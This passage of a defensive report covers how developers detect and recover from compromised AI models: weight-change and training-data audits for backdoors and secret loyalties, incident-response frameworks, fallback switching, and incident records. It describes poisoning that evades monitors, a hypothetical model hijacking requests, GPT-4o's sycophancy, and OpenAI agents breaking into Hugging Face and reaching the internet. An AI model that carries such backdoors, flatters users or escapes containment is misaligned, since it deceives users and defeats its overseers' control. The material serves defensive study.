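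A more recent method looks for a hidden trait in the changes training makes to the weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, designed it for subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. Unlike earlier preventive methods, it doesn't require the developer to know what the trait is.

The developer has the suspect model write training data for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. The copies' weights change in different ways because the tasks need different skills, but a trait inherited from the suspect model should change them all in much the same way. For any direction $v$ in which the weights could move, the researchers define its inconsistency as

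$$\rho(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar{c}(v)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}(v)$ is the average distance the copies moved in that direction and $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is the variance of those distances. The method finds the direction with the lowest inconsistency. Engineers can then exaggerate the movement in that direction and see how the model's answers change.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, exaggerating the movement made the model mention the favoured animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the model's other abilities. Egan and colleagues warn that the method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. They tested it only on animal preferences. The method is also built for copies that share the suspect model's base, and phantom transfer doesn't require a shared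 base.

A customer considering another company's model as a fallback can't use these methods and usually has to rely on behavioural tests or the developer's own audit.

### Going back to the training data

Training data can contain evidence of a compromise that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Lamerton and Roger mixed examples of loyalty to a principal with ordinary conversations in three proportions and trained a model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. Even when auditors knew who the principal was, no more than one of their 150 test conversations with each model revealed the loyalty.

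They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most concerning. They didn't tell it about the loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

This is much better than the behavioural audits, since one hit is enough to start an investigation. But the counts are tiny. A random 100 conversations from the three mixtures would contain about 12, six and three poisoned ones, so the monitor probably missed more than half. The task was also easy, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger note that subtler poison, such as phantom transfer, could evade this check. About 2% of the clean conversations also received the top rating, which is manageable in a small dataset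 but would make the poisoned conversations hard to find in a web-sized one.

A developer that already knows about a bad behaviour can instead try to trace it to the training examples that caused it (data attribution). One approach is to compute how training on each document would change the weights and check whether that change makes the behaviour more likely. Doing this for every document takes about as much computation as training the model again, so engineers would first narrow the search to likely documents. In the coding case, they could start with programs that contain both signs of American software and security flaws.

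Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open problem but consider it more tractable than filtering out every kind of poison. An inductive backdoor would make the search harder, since the documents that caused the behaviour may not resemble it. Attribution can't start until someone has noticed the behaviour, so it is more useful for working out when a compromise happened than for discovering one.

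### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit catches compromised models. Let $p$ be the probability of a compromise before the audit, $d$ the share of compromised models that the audit catches and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is compromised even though the audit found nothing is

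$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{no finding}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table uses the illustrative probabilities of compromise from the discussion of common-cause failure. These were 1% for a deployed model that nobody has reason to suspect, and about 21% for its fallback once the developer knows the deployed model is compromised. The table also assumes that the audit never flags a clean model.

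| Share of compromised models the audit catches | Deployed model, 1% before the audit | Fallback, 21% before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 21% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

An audit that catches one compromised model in 20 barely changes either probability. The fallback needs the better audit because its starting probability of compromise is higher. To lower that probability to 1%, where the deployed model started, the audit would have to catch about 96% of compromised models. False alarms make a clean result less reassuring, and an audit that flags clean and compromised models equally often provides no information.

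The percentages in the secret-loyalty study can't be used directly in this formula because they are shares of conversations, not of models. If 3% of conversations reveal a loyalty, an audit of 100 independent conversations has about a 95% chance of finding it. All three main models revealed their loyalty at least five times in 150 conversations when the auditors knew the principal, so a full audit could have caught each of them. The auditors who didn't know the principal found no loyalties, and more of the same tests would probably have added little. A developer with no specific suspicion is in the same position, so a black-box audit that finds nothing should barely change its view of whether the model is compromised.

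After discovering a compromise, the developer knows what behaviour to look for in the fallback. The fallback's 21% risk consists of a 20% chance that it shares the cause of the known compromise and about a 0.6% chance that it has a separate compromise. Suppose a test for the known behaviour would catch 99% of shared compromises but no separate ones. If the fallback passes, its risk falls to about 1%. This assumes that a shared cause produces the same behaviour in both models, which is plausible if both learned from the same poisoned text, but less so if an intruder had access to both and could have given each a different backdoor.

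## Deciding to switch, and carrying out the switch

Tests and audits give a developer a rough probability that a model is compromised, and someone has to decide whether that probability is high enough to justify withdrawing the model. In 2023, there was very little public work on what a company should do if a model proved dangerous after release. O'Brien and colleagues' framework, published that year, was the first full treatment of the question.

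### The 2023 framework

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting, names the people who can decide, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. During monitoring, it watches the model in use and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, staff contain the harm, look for its cause, and bring in the fallback. During follow-up, the developer fixes the problem, decides whether the model can return, and reviews why nobody caught the problem earlier.

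The framework includes five kinds of response, which a developer can combine. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking more about dangerous users and misbehaving models than about tampering, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how well each response would work against a compromised model.

| Response | Examples | Value against a compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Good if the attacker has to send the trigger, poor if ordinary requests contain it |
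| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Slows the damage |
| Restrict features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can read, stop users fine-tuning it | Good only if a filter can recognize the bad answers |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web access | Keeps the model away from the work where a fault would do most harm |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model and perhaps earlier versions, cut the power, destroy the files | Ends new harm from the model, but not harm from work it has already done |

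Blocking users would achieve little against the backdoored coding model, because any American programmer can set off the backdoor by accident. Requiring human review of the model's code changes would help somewhat, though reviewers would miss many of the flaws.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model hijacks other users' requests. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory. The security team then finds that the strange answers all concern biology, and a few customers confirm that they never asked about it. By five in the morning the team has concluded that someone hacked the service, and it shuts the model down.

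Tests later show that the model did the hacking. Because of this finding, the company cancels its plans to fine-tune the model and won't restore an earlier one without checking it first. If an outside hacker had been responsible, the earlier models would probably have been safe to use. But a tendency that developed in training could be present in all of them, so the company can't choose a fallback until it understands the cause.

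All of these responses require the developer to control access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, the developer can't withdraw the copies that other people are running.

### Comparing the costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the deployed model is compromised, $q$ the probability that the fallback is, and $L$ the loss if the model in use is compromised. Switching costs $C$, which covers the engineers' work, the interruption and the weaker service. Shutting down without a replacement costs $S$. The expected costs are then

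$$\text{continue: } pL \qquad \text{switch: } C + qL \qquad \text{shut down: } S$$

The table shows this calculation for the invented values $p = 0.05$, $L = 200$, $C = 4$ and $S = 9$, with dollar amounts in millions.

| Choice | Fallback has a 1% chance of compromise | Fallback has a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the deployed model | 10 | 10 |
| Switch to the fallback | 6 | 12 |
| Shut down | 9 | 9 |

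Switching is the cheapest option in the first case and the most expensive in the second. It costs less than shutting down only if $q$ is below $(S-C)/L$, or 2.5%. Few developers could confidently say whether a fallback's risk is 1% or 4%, so they should check whether the decision changes across the range of $q$ they find plausible.

Once the company confirms the compromise, continuing to run the model costs the full 200 million. The fallback's risk also rises, because whatever compromised the main model may have compromised the fallback too. At the 21% risk used earlier as an illustration, switching has an expected cost of 46 million, while shutting down still costs 9 million. If the fallback then passes a good test for the known behaviour, its risk falls to about 1% and the expected cost of switching falls to 6 million. On these figures, the company should shut down the service, test the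 fallback and switch only if it passes, which is close to what the developer does in the hijacking scenario.

The three harms also differ between customers. A design studio can do without its model for a week, but for an emergency service a shutdown may be more dangerous than a 4% risk. So the developer can reasonably shut the model down for some customers and switch others to the fallback.

The formulas leave out time, which matters when the compromise is only a suspicion. Suppose the loss of 200 million would build up evenly over 20 days, and one day of checking would settle whether the deployed model is compromised. Waiting that day costs $0.05 \times 10$, or 0.5 million on average. The one in 20 chance that the suspicion proves right and the company then shuts down, at a cost of 9 million, adds 0.45 million. The expected total is 0.95 million, less than the 6 million for switching at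 once. But if the whole loss could occur within the first hour, waiting would cost $0.05 \times 200$, or 10 million on average, and the company should act first and check afterwards.

Flaws in the coding model's work accumulate over months, and the operatives need time to exploit them. So it would probably be worth taking a day to repeat the researchers' test, especially if the company suspends the model's most sensitive uses in the meantime.

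### Triggers and authority

Some harm happens too quickly for people to intervene. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest automatic responses for cases with clear thresholds and for irreversible acts, such as a model sending out instructions for a new pathogen. They also want staff to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed, since developers won't foresee every kind of failure.

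The backdoored coding model would never set off an alarm based on complaints, because its users are satisfied. A mismatch between the weights in service and their reference hash is a more promising automatic trigger for detecting tampering, because it has few innocent causes and engineers can list most of them in advance. But a hash check would not detect this backdoor either, since the company approved the poisoned weights. A person would have to withdraw the model based on the researchers' finding.

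False alarms limit what a developer can automate. With the invented figures and a 1% risk in the fallback, switching after an alarm is worthwhile only if

$$p > q + \frac{C}{L} = 0.01 + \frac{4}{200} = 0.03$$

At least one alarm in 33 would have to be genuine, but the probe in the earlier example, which monitors a model's internal activity, produced about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Such an alarm could justify a closer look at one conversation, but not switching everyone to another model.

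Frequent false alarms also cause harm that the formula doesn't include. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many will start to assume the next one is false. They recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

An attacker who has compromised the fallback but can't reach the deployed model might also set off an alarm deliberately, so that the company switches to the compromised model. Staff should therefore check the fallback even when the evidence against the deployed model looks overwhelming, and consider who would benefit from the switch.

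O'Brien and colleagues describe some precedents for dividing the authority to act, but they don't say how a company should do it. Toyota let any production worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. The security lead in the hijacking scenario needs no further approval because the written plan covers that situation. A plan should name a deputy for each decision and state what the person on duty can do alone.

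Giving many people the authority to stop the model makes it easier for a disgruntled employee to take the service down. But if only a few executives have that authority, one of them could be the saboteur, or could hesitate because of the lost revenue. One solution is to let a single security lead stop the model but require several people from different teams to bring it back. Restoring the model requires more approval because a compromised model returned to service can do irreversible harm, while a mistaken stop costs money but can be reversed within hours.

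The person on duty also needs to believe that the company will support them if a reasonable decision turns out to be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest backing response plans with public commitments or with penalties for ignoring the plans. They note that a developer who withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful rival, so the company may abandon even a sound plan under pressure from its sales department.

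### The order of the steps

Once the company with the coding model has decided to act, it should first preserve the evidence. Investigators will need the exact weights in service, the system prompt, the access logs and the memories of any running agents to work out when the tampering began. NIST recommends collecting this kind of data and protecting its integrity in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), the successor to its 2012 guide. Engineers can copy the weights quickly, but the logs of millions of users are much larger, so they can turn off automatic deletion first and copy the logs later. If the model is doing serious harm every minute it runs, they should stop it first and accept that some evidence will be lost.

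Next, the security team revokes credentials. The operatives entered with engineers' stolen passwords, so the team has to replace those, along with the keys that sign models and the accounts that agents use. It should replace them all at once, because an intruder who loses one account may hurry to use the others. O'Brien and colleagues mention that defenders sometimes leave an attacker undisturbed at first to learn who they are and how they get in. That could make sense here for a day or two, as long as the attacker can't reach the stored backups.

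The company also has to stop agents that are already running on the compromised model. An agent may be halfway through a long task, with its own passwords and helper agents working under it. Engineers should save its memory and list of actions, then halt it along with its helpers and scheduled jobs. For agents on customers' machines, the company can refuse further requests to the model, but it can't recall commands the agents have already issued. A person should review unfinished changes before anyone merges them. If the fallback model just completed the task, it would build on work that may be flawed.

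The developer should move safety-critical customers first. In two of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer initially lets approved essential customers keep the model when it restricts everyone else. This spares them an interruption, but in the hijacking scenario they keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests while the team investigates. In another scenario, the company exempts no one because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts. If the model had a hidden backdoor, an exemption would leave a hospital or power company using the compromised model after everyone else had stopped. The developer should contact these customers directly and move them to the ordinary software or human staff they have agreed on, since the fallback model may not be ready yet.

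Engineers then load the fallback and check it, starting with the quickest tests. They can compare hashes and signatures while the files load. Next they run the researchers' test for the known backdoor, then try the model with the system prompt and safety classifiers it will use. If the fallback fails the backdoor test, the company has lost only a few hours and can move on to an older model.

Traffic should shift to the fallback in stages, perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. If the old model is confirmed to be compromised, users who haven't yet been moved should get no service, whereas in a routine update they would keep using the old model. Moving in stages still limits how many people an unexpected fault in the fallback would affect, and it reduces the risk of overloading the servers. Users should also start new conversations, because an old one contains text that the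 compromised model wrote, and the fallback would treat that text as part of its instructions.

The company needs to inform the authorities before most of this is finished. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer immediately alert relevant agencies and other companies whose models may have the same problem. Any developer that collected the same public code would want to search its data for the operatives' text. The company then needs to tell customers which dates and which work are affected, starting with safety-critical customers. A public announcement is harder to time, because it would prompt the operatives to exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them. Software companies handle a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, telling affected firms about a weakness before they tell the public.

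Finally, the company should write down the conditions for returning the model to service. O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and for outside testers to take part in the decision. They also advise developers to exclude emergencies from any promise of minimum uptime, because a contract that penalizes every hour offline encourages a hasty return. The original coding model should probably never return, since nobody knows how to prove that its backdoor is gone, so the conditions should describe the tests a retrained model must pass and name the people who will judge the results.

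### Switching one request at a time

Developers already move users between models routinely, though to limit misuse rather than to recover from a compromise. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic classifiers detect signs of suspicious cyber activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. The early version applied to whole accounts, and users whose legitimate work triggered it could regain access by joining a programme for trusted users. OpenAI planned to move to judging individual requests in most cases.

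Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 sooner by preparing a fallback to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that at launch the fallback covered every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, while customers could use Fable 5 for everything else. They call the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

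The rules have since become more specific. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes what happens when a request to either of two later models is flagged.

| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could be misused | No switch, with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
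| Some work on building advanced language models | No such check | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request | Anthropic blocks the request |

The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the older model unless the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, and then the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do.

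Companies that build their own software on Anthropic's models have to set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can name up to three fallback models for the system to try in order or, for most of Anthropic's models, let Anthropic choose the fallback. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch, so if the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer receives an error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

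It would do even less against a compromised model. The classifiers examine the request and the material the model reads, such as files and search results. A request for an ordinary login page looks harmless, so the coding model would answer it and add its flaw. The stronger model also stays in service. Anthropic's system keeps a record for about an hour that a conversation has moved to the fallback, but may try the original model again at any time. That is acceptable when the request is the problem, but after a compromise the developer has to take the model off the servers.

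Half-finished answers would also have to be handled differently. When a classifier interrupts an answer that is appearing word by word, the fallback model continues from the text already written. When the answer arrives all at once, the fallback starts afresh. Continuing avoids wasting the partial answer, but starting afresh is much safer if the first model might be compromised. The handling of groups of agents would have to change too. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent whose request is refused moves to the fallback, while the others stay on Fable 5. If Fable 5 were compromised, the agent on the fallback would still be working with material from compromised agents.

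These systems do prepare customers for a larger switch. A business that uses one has already chosen a second model and can see how well its prompts and tools work with that model. It can also tell from its records which model produced each answer, so after a compromise it can identify the suspect work. In an emergency, the business may still need to choose a different second model, because the fallback in these systems is an older model from the same company. That is a sensible choice for limiting dangerous knowledge, but the older model may share the compromise.

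Anthropic also lists mistakes to check for during a practice switch. Retry buttons and background jobs often build their own requests, and programmers forget to add the fallback to them. A shared setting can change over time until some requests have no protection. Refusals arrive as successful responses, so a monitor that counts errors won't include them. Anthropic advises customers to record every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to raise an alert when the two counts differ.

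### What company policies and laws require

Anthropic once promised to replace a model if it couldn't safeguard it adequately. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model was capable enough to require stronger safeguards against misuse or theft and the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it could use interim measures, such as switching to a less capable model for one subject. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and substitute one below the capability threshold.

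The promise concerned dangerous abilities, so a compromised model with modest abilities would not have triggered it. It also did not require the replacement to be free of tampering. The last-resort security measure was to delete the model's weights. Deletion would keep thieves from getting them, but after a compromise it would also destroy evidence, so a recovery plan should take precedence over a deletion rule where the two conflict.

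In the 2025 policy, Anthropic also committed to writing procedures for a security incident involving model weights and for restricting access to a deployed model in an emergency. It promised to run exercises to test whether staff were ready. These commitments were more useful for recovery than the promise of a replacement, because they applied regardless of the model's abilities.

Neither promise appears in the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, though the company may still hold such exercises. Anthropic explains the broader change to the policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves major decisions about models, and it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models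 safer. It also promised to delay a highly capable model when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Version 3.4 contains new plans that would help with a compromise. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders and training that departs from its published principles. For the most capable models, it recommends that every company limit what insiders can do, including the chief executive. It says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

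GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have written similar policies since Anthropic published the first, which included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows for a temporary shutdown if running a system would materially increase the chance of a catastrophe. These policies mostly concern what a model could help people do, so a developer could follow one carefully and still have no tested fallback for a model that someone has tampered with.

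California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorized changes to a model's weights count as such an incident if they result in death or injury. The company with the coding model might therefore have no duty to report under that provision, since its weights were the ones it meant to release and nobody has been hurt yet. O'Brien and colleagues advise alerting the authorities immediately, which is considerably more than the provision requires.

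Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be robust. It lists technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", as one way to achieve this, but doesn't make a backup compulsory. It also requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, including measures to detect and respond to such attacks.

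These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant usually falls into neither group. A power company that builds a high-risk control system on the same model would have to meet Article 15 itself, and would need its supplier's help to show that it had a backup good enough to switch to.

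## Rollbacks, suspensions and pauses on record

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to undo a change, withdraw a model or stop work on one, and each published some account of what happened. Two of the six cases below were ordinary faults. In another, somebody tampered with a chatbot's instructions. One followed a government order, and the last two followed misbehaviour by models that OpenAI was training or testing.

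| Case | Trigger | Time to discovery | Time to switch or stop | What took over | Terms of return | Lesson for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A fault in training made the model flatter users | About three days | Prompt patch the same night, then a rollback of about 24 hours | The previous version | New launch tests for flattery | Rollback is quick when nobody doubts the previous version |
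| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorized change to the system prompt | Within about a day, by users | Not published | The same model with a corrected prompt | Public prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring | Restoring the prompt doesn't close the way in |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Three faults in the serving software | Roughly three weeks before an investigation began | First fixes 8 to 30 days after each fault began | The same models on repaired software | More sensitive tests on live systems | An older model can share a serving fault |
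| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A legal order after a reported bypass of safeguards | Within three days of launch | The same evening | Opus 4.8 or the user's default model | End of the order, with a new classifier | A fallback already in service can take over within hours |
| OpenAI's research models, July and August 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and a new model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability | Not given in OpenAI's announcement of the pause | Immediate limits on tool use, then a two-week training pause | Nothing | Separate approval for each workload | Work can restart in stages |
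| OpenAI's research models, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | 15 minutes | Two and a half hours after the alert | Nothing | Training without internet access | An alert is little use if the shutdown fails |

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the sycophancy, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight, and that paying users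 were due to get it later on Tuesday 29 April.

The rollback took about 24 hours, even though OpenAI had been serving the old version only days before. The company says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A developer that has to load a model from storage should probably allow more time.

OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The company now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative, and it has promised to add sycophancy tests.

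The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company routinely tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them and tests the result. An insider could exploit this process by splitting a harmful change into parts that each pass, though the combined model would still have to pass the final tests.

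Honest ratings from ordinary users probably made the model behave worse, with no attacker involved. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an organized group of raters could do the same on purpose, so a developer investigating a sudden change in a model's character should check who supplied the ratings.

OpenAI could easily choose a fallback because the fault came from the latest round of post-training, and the previous version was recent and nobody had reason to distrust it. Anyone who chatted with the new version for a few minutes could also notice the flattery. The company with the backdoored coding model would have none of these advantages.

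### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find three overlapping faults in the summer of 2025, which were in its serving software and not in the model's weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives these dates.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, with the rollout finished by 18 September |
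| A bad setting put stray characters and errors into answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. At first the routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how work is shared between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests.

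Some users were affected much more than that average suggests, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. The same user could get one poor answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Ordinary tests can miss this. If the misrouted requests scored ten points lower on a test, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.08 points, far less than the standard error of about 1.4 points on a 1,000-question test. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which further hides the damage. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users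 had seen the problem. The same factors would help a saboteur who degraded one request in a hundred avoid detection.

The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This bug occurred only under certain conditions, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. The engineers eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

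Checking the weights against their reference hashes would have revealed none of these faults. Switching to another Claude model might not have helped either. Anthropic thinks the compiler bug may have affected even the much older Opus 3, so a customer who switched to it from Sonnet 4 could have hit the same bug. This is a common-cause failure, with the serving software as the shared component.

Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were much less affected. The second and third faults didn't affect those services, and the routing fault rarely did, reaching at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's. For a few weeks, the best fallback for Sonnet 4 was probably the same model on another company's platform. Switching platforms is a cheap precaution against faults and tampering in the serving software, though it wouldn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

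Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had a mitigation in place for each cause by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since said it will test quality continuously on the live service, where a routing fault would show up, as well as on models before release.

### The change to Grok's instructions

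Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change broke company policy and bypassed the usual review of prompts.

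Only this one of the six cases involved deliberate, unauthorized tampering. It was also about the easiest kind to repair, because the company could correct the prompt and keep the model. xAI said when the change was made but not when it was removed, so outsiders can't tell how long the recovery took. Users noticed quickly because the topic kept appearing in unrelated conversations. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African politics, it might have passed for a bias learned in training and lasted much longer.

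The statement doesn't name the person responsible or explain the motive. Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" had done it, and some people repeated this, but a chatbot's replies aren't reliable evidence of who edited its prompt. Investigators should rely on access logs instead.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a record of changes and gives the company an agreed version to restore. It protects users only if the servers actually run the published version, so xAI also needs an automatic comparison between the two. A system prompt is short enough to check every few seconds.

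The change in May was apparently not the first. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident with Grok in February. The company must have restored or replaced the prompt then, yet three months later someone with access could still put an unapproved instruction into service. Restoring a clean version is only a temporary repair if someone can make another unauthorized change.

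### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

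The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Nobody alleged that the model had a backdoor or that its training had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because weaker models, such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to the company, the order gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard to compare the two sides' reasoning.

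Anthropic's other models stayed in service. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the company told users that night their new chats would run on their chosen default model or on Opus 4.8, while open chats with Fable 5 would end with an error. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software would also get errors until they changed the software to request a different model.

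The switch was quick partly because Opus 4.8 was already answering the requests that Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few organizations can have come to depend on it. A sudden switch nine months after release would have disrupted many more.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more gradually, starting with a group of US organizations after government approval on 26 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they found them extraordinarily strong.

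Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic doesn't say whether the government required any of this in exchange for lifting the order. Separately, it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could help a developer or a government decide in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

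The model could come back after 18 days because the repair was outside the weights. A backdoored model would need a much deeper repair.

Backup plans built around technical failure tend to overlook the risk of legal orders. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes this order as the first known US use of export-control powers of its kind. The order named two closely related models and left Anthropic's others available. A broader order could have removed all of Anthropic's models, and customers would then have needed another supplier. Even a second American developer might not be enough for a hospital in Europe, because one order could apply to both.

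The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If a government issued a similar order while a developer was investigating a compromise, some of the engineers who knew the model best could lose access to it. A recovery plan should identify who could take over their work.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code. Staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

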